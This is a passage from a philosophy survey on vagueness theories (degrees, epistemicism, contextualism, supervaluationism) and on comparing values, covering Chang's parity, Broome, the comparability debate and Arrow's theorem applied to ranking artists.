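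A more serious difficulty arises with sentences containing "and", "or" and "not". In a standard version, "P and Q" has the lower of its two parts' degrees of truth, "P or Q" has the higher, and "not P" has 1 minus the degree of P. If "he is tall" is true to degree 0.5, then so are "he is not tall" and "he is tall and not tall". Most logicians would call the last sentence a contradiction and give it 0.

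The same rules give wrong results for penumbral truths. Suppose "Brown is great" is true to degree two-thirds and "Clark is great" to degree one-third. Then "Brown is not great" has degree one-third, and so does "Clark is great and Brown is not". But that last sentence should be completely false, because it counts the lesser novelist as great and the greater one as not. Fine made this point with a patch of colour on the border between pink and red. "It is pink" and "it is red" are equally doubtful, yet "it is pink and it is red" is false, while "it is pink and it is pink" is only doubtful. He concluded that we can't work out the value of an "and" sentence from the values of its parts alone.

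The rule for "or" has a similar weakness. If a man is on the border between average height and tall, we can't confidently call him either, but we can confidently say that he is one or the other. Yet the rule makes the combined sentence no truer than the truer of its two parts.

Smith (2017), in *Undead argument*, complains that critics keep making this kind of objection although degree theorists have rebutted it several times. Part of the dispute is about what speakers say of borderline cases, which experiments can test. Robert Williams, in a survey also called *Vagueness*, points out that it also matters what the numbers mean. If 0.5 means "neither true nor false", giving that value to "tall and not tall" is less strange than if it means "half true". He also describes a different kind of degree, the share of sharpenings on which a sentence is true. In the example with four novelists, "Brown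 is great" gets two-thirds and "Clark is great" one-third, as before, but "Clark is great and Brown is not" gets 0, because it is true on no sharpening. This is the right answer, but getting it requires giving up the simple rule for "and".

Both kinds of degree raise a worry about false precision. Williams asks whether it is plausible that a man is bald to degree 0.5456 exactly. A theory meant to avoid one sharp line now has infinitely many, such as the line between sentences that are true to degree 0.5456 and those that are truer. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury remarked that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it." The encyclopedia's *Vagueness* suggests the reply that one straight line is a bad model of a circle, but a polygon becomes a better one as it gains sides. If degrees are a similar model, they may represent the gradual change from great to dull quite well, but we should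 not treat the later decimal places as facts about the play.

### Boundaries that nobody can know

On the epistemic view, a vague word has a sharp boundary, and it is vague because we don't know where that boundary is. One step of the sorites is false, and standard logic needs no revision. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, illustrates the view with the heights of the male students at one university. There is an exact height at which a student starts to count as tall, perhaps 177.2 cm, but nobody knows what it is.

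One objection is that people invented the word "tall" and never chose a height at which it starts to apply. Timothy Williamson, who defended the epistemic view in a 1994 book, answers that the boundary depends on how all speakers are disposed to use the word. Nobody knows all those dispositions, or exactly how they combine to fix a meaning. The encyclopedia's *Vagueness* compares the boundary, on his account, to the weather far in the future, which depends on countless small causes that nobody can track.

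Williamson also has to explain why we can't find the boundary by asking enough people or thinking harder. He starts from the idea that a belief is not knowledge if it is true only by luck. Suppose the boundary is at 177.2 cm and someone believes that a student of exactly that height is tall. She is right. But if speakers had used the word very slightly differently, the boundary would have been at 177.3 cm, and she would have held the same belief and been wrong. We can therefore know that a student is tall only if he is above the boundary by some margin. With a margin of at least 0.1 cm, the argument runs:

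1. If someone knows that a student of a certain height is tall, then a student 0.1 cm shorter is also tall.
2. To know that the boundary is at 177.2 cm, she must know that a student of 177.2 cm is tall and that a student of 177.1 cm is not.
3. If she knew that a student of 177.2 cm is tall, then by premise 1 a student of 177.1 cm would be tall.
4. He isn't, because the boundary is at 177.2 cm.
5. So she can't know where the boundary is.

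Premise 1 resembles the sorites premise, but it can't generate a sorites. If someone *knows* that one height is tall, the premise implies that a second height *is* tall, but we can't apply it again unless someone also knows that the second height is tall.

Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, thought that without explanations like Williamson's the epistemic view would hardly be better than superstition. He also credited it with the insight that the absence of sharp boundaries in vague words is a theoretical claim about how we use them, not something we observe. Williamson's explanation is open to dispute. In *Epistemicism about vagueness and meta-linguistic safety*, Magidor and Kearns use cases to argue that a person can have knowledge even when her belief fails Williamson's test for luck. They add that even if knowledge required passing the test, this would not show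 that cut-offs are unknowable.

It is also unclear why hidden boundaries seem so incredible if they exist. Williams compares them with a lottery. We are comfortable thinking that one ticket will win, even though we don't know which, but few people are comfortable thinking that one particular hair separates the bald from the rest. The philosopher Hartry Field observed that a rational man can't fear that he has just passed the threshold of old age, although he can easily fear an illness he knows nothing about.

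If Williamson is right, the question of whether Clark is a great novelist has an answer that nobody will ever know. The sceptic is then wrong that the question has no answer, but right that critics should stop looking for one. The argument gives no reason to doubt that Adams is great, because she is far from any boundary.

### Boundaries that move

Contextualists think that the boundary of a vague word shifts as people use it. This is a stronger claim than saying that "tall" means one thing for toddlers and another for adults. In Mahtani's example, the comparison is limited to one group of students, and some of them are still borderline.

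In a 1994 paper, Diana Raffman described someone who classifies each item in a sorites series in turn. Suppose a critic reads the versions of *King Lear* in order and calls each one great until, at some point, she says "not great". Raffman hypothesised that the critic's standard shifts at that moment, so that if asked to go back, she would now also call the previous few versions not great. She therefore never calls one version great and its neighbour not great by the same standard. The general premise seems true because we consider the versions in pairs, and the boundary never falls between the two we are comparing. But no single standard makes all the steps true together, so the paradox depends on changing the standard partway through.

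Delia Graff Fara argued that the boundary of a vague word shifts because of our interests. Someone who wants a cherry tree for her garden will treat two trees of nearly equal height as the same, because telling them apart isn't worth the trouble. Fara believed that a sharp boundary exists at every moment, but never between the two things we are comparing.

Jason Stanley objected that a word's meaning can't shift partway through some sentences. In "Jack is tired now and Jill is too", both people must be tired at the same time, because the second half takes the meaning of "now" from the first. We can build a sorites in the same way: "If that is a heap, then that is too, and if that is, then that is." Raffman replied that vague words don't work like "now". In "That elephant is big, and so is that flea", we change the standard for "big" halfway through. Critics also say that her account explains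 why a person moving along a series notices no sudden change, but that the paradox is about the series itself and would arise even if nobody classified anything.

### Borderline cases of borderline cases

In the novelist example, the sharpenings required two, three or four excellent novels. It seems arbitrary to stop at four, and a sharpening that required five might be a borderline case of admissibility. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. Fine's example is James, who has slightly fewer hairs than his borderline-bald friend Herbert and may be a borderline case of a borderline case.

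Higher-order vagueness creates a version of the original problem for every theory. Mahtani explains that supervaluationists remove one sharp boundary, between tall and not tall, and seem to put two in its place. One separates the heights that count as tall on every way of making "tall" precise from the rest, and the other separates the heights that count as tall on none from the rest. Degree theorists need a lowest height at which "he is tall" is true to degree 1. Contextualists have to say how early in a series a speaker may switch from "tall" to "not tall", and that point looks no sharper than the original boundary.

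The supervaluationist Rosanna Keefe has replied that "admissible sharpening" is a vague expression too, so the theory need not contain any sharp lines. Her reply is consistent, but it means that supervaluationists explain vague language using a term that is itself vague.

The epistemic view deals with higher-order vagueness more easily. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of 'Vagueness'*, notes that his explanation of our ignorance predicts it. Suppose the boundary of "tall" is at 177 cm and knowledge requires a margin of one centimetre. We can then know that a student is tall only if he is at least 178 cm, and by the same reasoning we can know that we know it only if he is at least 179 cm. At 178.5 cm, we can know that he is tall but cannot know that we know. But this adds a new hidden boundary at each level, and anyone who found the first one incredible will probably find the others incredible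 too.

Some philosophers, including Wright, think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. They point out that people don't ordinarily talk about borderline borderline cases. Those who think it is real reply that people rarely say "a million million" either, although the phrase is meaningful.

### Why supervaluationists require unanimity

Supervaluationism can seem too strict, because a single dissenting sharpening is enough to stop a sentence being true. Majority rule might seem more sensible. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, compared the two with tools from the study of how courts and expert panels combine their members' verdicts. They treated each sharpening, or more generally each "perspective", as a member of the panel, and proved that supervaluationism is the only rule that meets all of these conditions:

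1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of verdicts, as long as each perspective follows standard logic.
2. **Consequence-closed truth.** Whatever follows logically from true sentences is also true.
3. **Global unanimity preservation.** If all the perspectives give the same verdict on every sentence, the rule keeps those verdicts.
4. **Sentence-wise independence.** Whether a sentence is true overall depends only on the verdicts on that sentence.
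5. **Sensitivity.** Every perspective can make a difference to the result in at least one possible situation.

They illustrate the difference from majority rule with a table, part of which is slightly reworded below. P might be "the novel is long" and Q "the novel is funny", where the novel is a borderline case of both.

| | P | Q | P and Q | P or not P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective 1 | True | True | True | True |
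| Perspective 2 | True | False | False | True |
| Perspective 3 | False | True | False | True |
| Majority rule | True | True | False | True |
| Supervaluationism | Neither | Neither | Neither | True |

Under majority rule, the novel is long and it is funny, but it is not both. This breaks the second condition, so we could no longer trust a valid argument even when its premises are true. Supervaluationism avoids the contradiction by leaving open whether the novel is long, whether it is funny, and whether it is both.

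In the proof, a group of perspectives is decisive if a sentence is true overall whenever it is true on exactly those perspectives. If one decisive group makes P true and another makes Q true, then "P and Q" must also be true, because it follows from them. But "P and Q" may be true only on the perspectives that belong to both groups, so that overlap must be decisive too. Repeating this leads to a smallest decisive group, and a sentence is true overall exactly when it is true on every perspective in that group. Under the fifth condition, no perspective is irrelevant, so the smallest group must include all of them.

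Supervaluationism fails a further condition that many people would want, that every sentence be either true or false. List and colleagues show that no rule can meet this condition together with the other five. If we keep it and drop sensitivity, a single perspective must determine which sentences are true, regardless of the others. List and colleagues point out that the epistemic view has this structure, because it holds that one sharpening is correct even though we can't tell which.

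The theorem doesn't prove that supervaluationism is true, because someone may reject one of its conditions. Degree theorists who calculate the value of "P and Q" from the values of P and Q reject the fourth. Another option is to require that a sentence be true on a large majority of sharpenings. For sentences as simply connected as P, Q and "P and Q", List and colleagues show that a threshold above two-thirds prevents contradictions. But if P and Q are each true on 70 sharpenings out of 100, "P and Q" may be true on only 40, so the conclusion can miss the threshold even though both premises pass it.

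Majority rule gives consistent results when the sharpenings of a single vague word differ only in where they put the cut-off. We can then arrange them in a line, and the majority always agrees with the one in the middle. Among the four novelists, majority rule would make Brown great and Clark not great, as the sharpening "at least three" does, but this puts a sharp line between two borderline cases. List and colleagues call such an arrangement of sharpenings a very demanding condition, and see no reason to expect it when several vague words are involved.

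### What the theories agree on

The theories disagree about the student of 177 cm, but they agree about clear cases. A male student who is 200 cm tall is tall on every sharpening, and in degree theories "he is tall" is true to degree 1. On the epistemic view he is far enough above the boundary for us to know that he is tall, and contextualists don't think the boundary moves far enough to exclude him. On all of these theories, a student of 100 cm is not tall.

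They also agree that if Clark is great, so is Brown, provided that Brown is the better novelist. That conditional is true on every sharpening of "great", and on the epistemic view it is true wherever the hidden boundary lies. It is true to degree 1 by Łukasiewicz's rule, since "Brown is great" is at least as true as "Clark is great". A contextualist can accept it as long as the standard for greatness stays the same in both halves.

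However, all these theories take the clear cases as given. An admissible sharpening must respect them, so supervaluationists can't use sharpenings to prove that Shakespeare is a clear case of a great writer. If he is one, then "Shakespeare was a great writer" is true on all of them, even though "great" has no known boundary. Tolstoy would say that most critics started from the wrong list of great writers.

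## Comparing two things when neither seems better and they are not equal

The editor compiling a guide to great novelists could reason about Brown and Clark because everyone ranked Brown above Clark. But many pairs of artists have no agreed ranking. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Each was more creative than the other in some respects, and it isn't obvious how they compare overall.

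Her question is about one quality, creativity, and she thinks every comparison must specify a quality. "Mozart was better than Michelangelo" is incomplete until we know whether the speaker means better at creating things, playing chess or spelling.

According to a well-known argument, the two men aren't tied, even if someone can't choose between them.

### The small-improvement argument

Ronald de Sousa introduced this argument in 1974, and Joseph Raz later made it influential in debates about value. Here the argument uses an imaginary composer, Mozart-plus, who was exactly like Mozart except that his harmony was slightly more inventive, which made him slightly more creative.

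1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other.
2. Mozart-plus was more creative than Mozart.
3. Mozart-plus was not more creative than Michelangelo.
4. If Mozart and Michelangelo had been equally creative, anyone more creative than Mozart would also have been more creative than Michelangelo.
5. So Mozart and Michelangelo were not equally creative.

Premise 4 is easy to accept for things like weight. If two sacks of flour weigh exactly the same, adding a gram to one makes it heavier. But making Mozart's harmony slightly more inventive doesn't seem to settle whether he was a greater artist than Michelangelo.

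Premises 1 and 3 are easier to doubt. Perhaps one of the two men was more creative and we can't tell which. The philosopher Donald Regan raised this objection against Raz, and Chang answers with a case where ignorance is hard to believe. A woman tastes a sharp, pungent cup of coffee and a soothing, fragrant cup of jasmine tea. She finds that neither tastes better to her. A more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better to her than this one, but still not better than the coffee. She is the authority on what tastes better to her, so it is hard to see what fact she could be missing.

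Chang admits that nobody has that kind of authority about creativity, so she adds the case of a philosophy department deciding which of two candidates, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in her writings. The committee members read everything, collect opinions from around the world, argue at length, and conclude that neither has shown more. Chang says they have positive evidence for this conclusion, and don't merely lack evidence that one candidate has shown more. But a careful committee would probably reach the same conclusion if Aye were ahead by a margin too small to notice, so this case is weaker than the one about coffee and tea.

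Chang also gives a version that doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about a particular pair. Suppose a law career paying $30,000 a year would be worse than a certain philosophy career, but one paying $300,000 would be better. She finds it plausible that one extra dollar can't turn the law career from worse to better. If so, at some salary in between, say $90,000, law is neither better nor worse. If the two careers were equally good at that salary, law would be worse at $89,999.50 and better at $90,000.50. But then one dollar would turn law from worse to better, so the careers can't be equally good at $90,000 either.

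Someone who believes in an exact but hidden ranking will reject the assumption about the dollar. They have to accept that some dollar does make the difference, which many people will find hard to believe.

### Four explanations

Philosophers have explained hard pairs like Mozart and Michelangelo in four main ways.

| Explanation | Was one man more creative, or were they equal? | Why we can't say which |
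|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yes | We don't know enough |
| Vagueness | Yes, but different sharpenings of "more creative" give different answers | The pair is a borderline case |
| Incomparability | No | No relation of this kind holds between them |
| Parity | No | They stand in a fourth relation |

Raz argued that some options are incomparable. On his view, even someone who knew everything about two such options could not rank them or call them equal, because there would be no ranking to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes this from incommensurability, which it takes to be the lack of a cardinal scale. Raz used the two words interchangeably, but things can be incommensurable without being incomparable. For example, a scale that only ranks minerals by hardness shows which of two is harder, but not by how much.

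Chang points out that her rivals assume what she calls the Trichotomy Thesis, which says that if two things are comparable, then one is better or they are equally good. She thinks that some things are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good, and she calls such things "on a par".

If "incomparable" means that neither thing is better and they are not equal, then parity is impossible by definition. Chang replies by imagining someone who recognises only "better" and "worse", and so calls two equally good things incomparable. That person seems to have overlooked equality, and Chang thinks that most philosophers have similarly overlooked parity. On her account, two things are comparable if a positive relation holds between them, meaning one that specifies how they compare. "Better than" is positive in this sense, unlike "not better than".

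Chang also thinks the difference matters for practical decisions. Many philosophers hold that a choice between two options can be justified only if the options are comparable. If they are right, a choice between two incomparable careers cannot be justified, but a choice between two careers that are on a par may be.

### The chaining argument

If the small-improvement argument works, Mozart is neither better nor worse than Michelangelo, and the two are not equally good. To show that they are still comparable, Chang starts with Talentlessi, an imaginary sculptor who is very bad.

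1. Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable.
2. A chain of imaginary sculptors leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, in which each differs from the next by a small change in one respect of creativity.
3. If two very different artists are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect can't make them incomparable.
4. So Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the chain, including Michelangelo.
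5. By the small-improvement argument, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative, and they were not equally creative.
6. So they stand in some fourth relation, which is parity.

Premise 2 can fail if a long series of small changes brings in something new. Chang's example is a legal career whose salary rises in small steps from $82,000 to $515,600. By the end, the career also offers membership of the upper class, which the original did not, so the two no longer differ only in salary. Chang replies that her argument needs only one series that brings in nothing new, and the series of sculptors seems to be one.

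Premise 3 has exceptions too, as Chang concedes. Suppose nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, so that an outcome counts as better only if someone gains and no one loses. In one outcome Ann has 10 units of well-being and Ben has 9, and in another Ann has 9 and Ben has 10. These outcomes are incomparable. But a small change in one respect, raising Ann's 9 to 10, makes them comparable. The second outcome is now better than the first, since Ben gains and Ann loses nothing.

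Chang therefore limits premise 3 to cases in which we can balance one respect against another, and she says we have to decide case by case whether a given pair meets this condition. Her opponent can deny that Mozart and Michelangelo meet it, since someone who thinks they are incomparable may well think so because nothing in music can be balanced against anything in sculpture. In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), Chang had argued that there is no incomparability among bearers of value. The later paper allows for some incomparability when the respects can't be balanced.

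### Is the chaining argument a sorites?

The chaining argument has the form of a sorites, because it moves by tiny steps from a clear case of "comparable with Mozart" to a disputed one. Chang replies that some good arguments have this form. For example, zero is a natural number, and if any number is a natural number, so is the next, so a million is a natural number. The form is unreliable only when the key word is vague, as "heap" is. She suggests that "comparable" may not be vague, since things can't be more or less comparable, but she doesn't treat this as decisive.

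Her main defence is that hard pairs are not borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good". Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that even if this is right, "comparable with Mozart" could be vague in the same way as "rich". Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo are definitely incomparable. Mozart and Talentlessi are definitely comparable, so comparability must give way to incomparability somewhere in the chain, and the boundary may be blurred. We would find it hard to believe that one small improvement could make a sculptor incomparable with Mozart, just as we doubt that one pound could make someone rich. Premise 3 would then seem true at every step even though it was false.

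If the boundary is sharp instead, the argument is not a sorites, but premise 3 is then just the claim that no such boundary exists. Anyone who believes in one will reject the premise, so Chang would have to defend it on other grounds. Elson concludes that the chaining argument can't persuade the people it was meant for.

Elson's objection shows that the argument gives a neutral reader little reason to believe in parity, since an opponent can explain equally well why its key premise is so attractive. He doesn't claim to have refuted parity, or even to have proved that the argument is a sorites. In an ordinary sorites about wealth, we know that something has gone wrong because the conclusion is that a millionaire isn't rich. But nobody knows independently of the argument that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable.

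### Vagueness and Broome's collapsing principle

John Broome argued in 1997 that apparent incomparability is really vagueness in "better than". On this view, "Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo" is a borderline case, like "Herbert is bald". Elson suggests that the vagueness could come from the many acceptable ways of weighing the different aspects of creativity. Mozart ranks first on some weightings, Michelangelo ranks first on others, and the two may be equal on a few.

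This would explain why a small improvement doesn't settle who was more creative. Mozart-plus was definitely more creative than Mozart, and he ranks above Michelangelo on every weighting that puts Mozart first. But Michelangelo still ranks above Mozart-plus on weightings that put him far ahead of Mozart. No single weighting makes premises 1, 2 and 3 of the small-improvement argument true together, so the argument doesn't establish its conclusion.

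Broome also had an argument that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. It relies on his collapsing principle. Applied to creativity, the principle is that if one artist was not more creative than another, and it is not definitely false that the other was more creative, then the other *was* more creative. This has some appeal, because even the slightest advantage is enough to make one thing heavier or taller than another. With the sculptors, the argument runs roughly as follows:

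1. Suppose that some sculptors are incomparable with Mozart, and that they form a middle group between those who were less creative than he was and those who were more creative.
2. This group has no sharp upper edge.
3. So there is a sculptor near the edge who was definitely not less creative than Mozart, but of whom it is unsettled whether he was more creative.
4. By the collapsing principle, he was more creative than Mozart.
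5. But then the matter is settled, which contradicts step 3.

Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore either say that the group has a sharp boundary, which is hard to believe, or deny that the group exists.

Carlson (2004), in *Broome's argument against value incomparability*, argued that the collapsing principle itself is doubtful, using a counterexample about alarm clocks. Suppose that two clocks are alike except that only one is waterproof, and that neither is likely to get wet. It may be unsettled whether being waterproof makes an alarm clock better. The ordinary clock is certainly not better, so the collapsing principle implies that the waterproof clock is better, even though we supposed that this was unsettled. Broome objected that it can't be indeterminate whether a feature contributes to a thing's value.

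*The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) gives a counterexample that avoids this objection because it concerns only weight. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is unsettled whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The bronze that the statue contained before the soldering (the old bronze) is not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the old bronze, so by the principle the statue is heavier. Similarly, the statue is not heavier than the old bronze and the crown together, and it is not definitely false that they are heavier than the statue, so by the principle they are heavier. The principle therefore has the plainly false implication that the statue weighs more than the old bronze but less than the old bronze and the crown together, as if it included only part of the crown.

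Philosophers have proposed revised versions of the collapsing principle, but Dorr and colleagues call these versions highly controversial. The failure of this argument doesn't refute Broome's view, since hard pairs could be borderline cases even if the principle is false.

One of Chang's two objections to the view itself is that borderline cases feel different from comparisons like the one between Aye and Bea. If Herbert is borderline bald, we are about as willing to call him bald as not bald. But after studying Aye and Bea, we are inclined to say that Aye is not more talented, and not at all inclined to say that she is.

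Her other objection concerns how we would settle such cases. Suppose Jack must put Herbert in a pile marked "bald" or one marked "not bald", and nothing depends on the result. He may toss a coin, and if Jill puts Herbert in the other pile, they don't really disagree. But if they differ about whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, or about how much weight to give originality, they do disagree, and each can give reasons. Chang allows that some questions about creativity are vague in the ordinary way, such as whether fame during an artist's lifetime counts towards it. Jack and Jill could settle that question by agreeing on a definition.

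Dorr and colleagues answer by imagining a row of careers that alternates between two professions. Each career differs slightly from the one before, and the row begins with careers that are not good and ends with ones that are. Someone who believes in incomparability will say of each pair of neighbours that neither is better, and will also be inclined to deny that the later career is good and the earlier one isn't. Those denials can't all be true, because the careers must become good somewhere in the row, so they have the usual mark of vagueness. Yet the denials feel no different from the judgements that neither neighbour is better, and flipping a coin is no more useful for choosing where good careers begin than for choosing which neighbour is better. If that is right, neither of Chang's tests can separate hard comparisons from vagueness.

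This reply seems strong against the objection about feelings. The point about disagreement is harder to dismiss, since people do argue about how much originality matters, while nobody argues about exactly how many hairs a person can have and still be bald. But people also argue about whether someone is a good artist, and "good artist" is surely vague. So Chang's observation may show only that coin-tossing is a bad test of vagueness for evaluative words.

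### The case for comparability

Dorr and colleagues defend a principle they call Comparability, which says that of any two things that have a quality to some degree, one has at least as much of it as the other. The phrase "to some degree" excludes nonsensical comparisons, such as whether the number five is bluer than a car. Parity would violate this principle because Chang, although she calls things on a par "comparable", denies that either is at least as good as the other.

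The principle conflicts with a long tradition. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1921 that if one scientific generalisation rests on more experiments, another on more varied ones, and a third is wider in scope, there is surely no answer to which is the most probable. In 1975 Hans Kamp described two men, one quicker-witted and the other better at mathematical problems. He thought that nobody could truly say that either man was cleverer, because we have no rule for weighing these abilities against each other.

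The case for the principle comes from the way people reason. The inference "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's is better" sounds valid, as do similar inferences with almost any adjective, including invented ones. But if two papers could be incomparable or on a par, the premise could be true and the conclusion false. Dorr and colleagues argue that the best explanation of why we accept the inference is that such pairs don't exist.

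The inference "Kara is healthy and Sam isn't, so Kara is healthier than Sam" follows a pattern that Dorr and colleagues call Strong Monotonicity. This pattern is hard to reconcile with incomparability. Suppose that a career as a clarinettist just falls short of being good, and that the same career with ten dollars more a year is good. Someone who accepts the small-improvement argument will expect some career in law to be incomparable with both. If the law career is good, then by Strong Monotonicity it is better than the lower-paid clarinet career. If it is not good, then the higher-paid clarinet career is better than it. Either way, the law career is comparable with one of the clarinet careers.

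The small-improvement argument gives us no reason to expect that incomparability stops wherever "good" begins, as an opponent could claim. The same reasoning applies to "very good", "extremely good" and "one of the ten best", so the opponent would have to say that incomparability stops in a great many places.

The alternative is to reject the inference. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) replies to the arguments based on Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility that some things are incomparable. One way to reject the inference is to say that a good career is one better than some benchmark, such as a clarinettist's job at a modest salary. The same job with ten dollars more is better than the benchmark, so it is good. A law career incomparable with the benchmark is not better than it, so it is not good. But the law career may also be incomparable with the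 better-paid clarinet job, in which case one career is good and the other is not, yet neither is better. Exceptions like this would arise only near the benchmark, which could be why people rarely notice them.

Dorr and colleagues doubt that this explanation goes far enough. The general statement that any healthy person is healthier than anyone who isn't healthy also sounds plainly true, and it covers people both near the boundary and far from it. An opponent has to say that this statement is false and that nearly everyone is wrong about it.

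However, Dorr and colleagues must explain away some widespread judgements too. Many people would say that neither George Carlin nor Richard Pryor was the funnier comedian, and that they weren't equally funny either. Dorr and colleagues compare this with saying that a man "is not bald, but he is also not not bald". Taken literally, that is a contradiction, so we hear it as "not definitely bald, and not definitely not bald". They suggest that people who say neither comedian was funnier similarly mean only that neither was definitely funnier. They also note that defenders of incomparability tend to hedge here, saying for example that we "might claim" that neither of two things is better.

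They add that the small-improvement argument would also count, wrongly, against ordinary claims that two things are equally good. If the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, someone could ask whether one more term of teaching would have made the first CV better than the second. Most people would find the question silly. "Equally good" is often a loose expression, like "three o'clock", and the small-improvement argument may seem convincing because it starts with a loose comparison and then switches to an exact one.

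Comparability has some surprising consequences, which Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) accept in *Consequences of comparability*. If preferring one thing to another is just liking it more, then anyone who has preferences about two careers must prefer one of them or be indifferent between them. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl suspect that almost everyone else would reject this. This consequence gives a critic some reason to doubt comparability.

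The principle implies that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, less creative, or equally creative, but we can't infer from it which of these is true. Dorr and colleagues think that apparent violations of the principle are borderline cases, so a critic who accepts their view has no more reason than before to call either artist more creative.

### One hard pair does not make every pair hard

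All four explanations allow that Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi. If we cannot rank Mozart against Michelangelo because of ignorance, we can still recognise a very large difference like the one between Mozart and Talentlessi. If the reason is vagueness, Mozart still ranks above Talentlessi on every acceptable weighting. Chang starts her chain with the comparison between Mozart and Talentlessi, and Elson, who rejects the chaining argument, calls that comparison uncontroversial.

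People who believe in incomparability can accept that some things of different types are comparable. Carlson (2003) distinguishes total incomparability, in which everything of one type is incomparable with everything of another, from partial incomparability, in which only some things are. A very successful career as a stuntman might be clearly better for someone than a very poor career as a philosopher, and a very successful career as a philosopher might be clearly better than a very poor one as a stuntman. Perhaps only careers that are about equally successful in their own fields are incomparable. Someone who insists that music and sculpture are totally incomparable has to deny that Mozart was more creative than the worst sculptor who ever lived.

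So even if nobody can rank the greatest artists, none of the four explanations supports the sceptic's conclusion that nobody can rank artists at all.

Calling two artists equal because neither seems better is also a mistake. Suppose a jury does this for Mozart and Michelangelo, then for Michelangelo and a slightly less creative Mozart, then for that Mozart and a slightly less creative Michelangelo. If equality carries over from one pair to the next, continuing this way will eventually force the jury to rank Mozart equal to Talentlessi. The jury can avoid this by recording "no verdict" instead, because having no verdict on A and B and none on B and C doesn't imply having none on A and C.

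The jury will still find no exact point where its comparisons become easy. The number of hard comparisons depends largely on how much people can reasonably disagree about the importance of each aspect of creativity. If all the reasonable weightings are similar, only artists of similar talent will be hard to rank, but if the weightings vary widely, even two artists of quite different talent may be hard to rank when they have different strengths.

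## Combining several respects into one overall verdict

How many artists are hard to rank may depend on which weightings are reasonable. A weighting combines several dimensions into one overall verdict. For example, if Bill has better muscles and joints than Suzy but a worse heart, we can't say who is healthier overall until we combine these dimensions.

Philosophers call the step from separate dimensions to an overall verdict "aggregation". D'Ambrosio and Hedden, in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, say that context helps pick out the dimensions. In one conversation, for example, "athletic" may depend on speed, agility and endurance. But context often does not settle how to combine these dimensions.

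Different words may need different rules. The linguist Galit Sassoon proposed that a person is healthy if she does well enough in every dimension of health, sick if she does badly in at least one, and intelligent if she does well enough in a certain number of dimensions of intelligence. These rules are somewhat plausible for calling someone healthy or sick, but D'Ambrosio and Hedden object to using such rules for comparisons. If "more intelligent" meant "does well enough in more dimensions", two people who did well enough in the same dimensions would be equally intelligent, even if one did better than the other in all of them.

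The French critic Roger de Piles tried to combine the dimensions of painting with numbers. In 1708 he published a table that scored well-known painters out of 20 for composition, drawing, colour and expression. Composition is the arrangement of a picture, and expression here means the showing of human feeling. These are six of his rows, as reprinted by Graddy, in *The Extraordinary Art Critic Roger de Piles (1635-1709)*, with the totals added:

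| Painter | Composition | Drawing | Colour | Expression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raphael | 17 | 18 | 12 | 18 | 65 |
| Rubens | 18 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 65 |
| Titian | 12 | 15 | 18 | 6 | 51 |
| Michelangelo | 8 | 17 | 4 | 8 | 37 |
| Caravaggio | 6 | 6 | 16 | 0 | 28 |
| Giovanni Bellini | 4 | 6 | 14 | 0 | 24 |

Adding the scores is only one way to combine them, and a famous theorem seems to show that no way is acceptable.

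### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could combine its members' preferences into a single ranking. D'Ambrosio and Hedden apply his result to words like "healthy" by putting dimensions in the place of people. For artists, the conditions are:

1. Each dimension gives only a ranking. We can tell which of two artists draws better, but not by how much, and we can't compare a gap in drawing with a gap in colour.
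2. The overall result is a full and consistent ranking. It covers every pair, and if A is at least as great as B, and B is at least as great as C, then A is at least as great as C.
3. The rule works for every possible set of scores.
4. An artist who does better than another in every dimension is greater overall.
5. The overall order of two artists depends only on how those two do, and not on any third artist.
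6. No dimension is a dictator, meaning one whose ranking always prevails when it puts one artist above another.

Arrow proved that if there are at least three artists and a finite number of dimensions, no rule can meet all six conditions.

Suppose that only composition, drawing and colour matter in painting, and that we rank one painter above another if he does better in most of them. Rubens beats Raphael in composition and colour. Raphael beats Titian in composition and drawing. But Titian beats Rubens in drawing and colour, so the ranking is circular, which breaks condition 2. This is an example of Condorcet's paradox from voting theory.

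We could try to avoid the cycle by keeping the first two verdicts and dropping the third. Rubens is then above Raphael, who is above Titian, so Rubens must be above Titian, although he does better than Titian only in composition. By condition 5, this ranking can't depend on Raphael's scores, so Rubens must rank above Titian whenever composition favours Rubens and the other two dimensions favour Titian. Arrow's proof shows that letting one dimension override the others in this way can't be limited to one pair of painters, and that some dimension ends up as a dictator.

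If all six of Arrow's conditions applied to "great", one painter could be greater than another in some respect but never greater overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible because people use such words successfully. A sceptic could answer that people only seem to do so, but would also have to defend all six conditions, and the first two are open to doubt.

### Three ways out

One way out is to accept that "greater than" can go round in a circle. We can then use majority rule, which the mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions when we have only rankings to work with. One of those conditions is that all the dimensions count equally. That makes sense for voters, because it would be unfair to give one person's vote more weight than another's, but caring more about colour than drawing isn't unfair to anyone. Most philosophers also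 think such circles are impossible.

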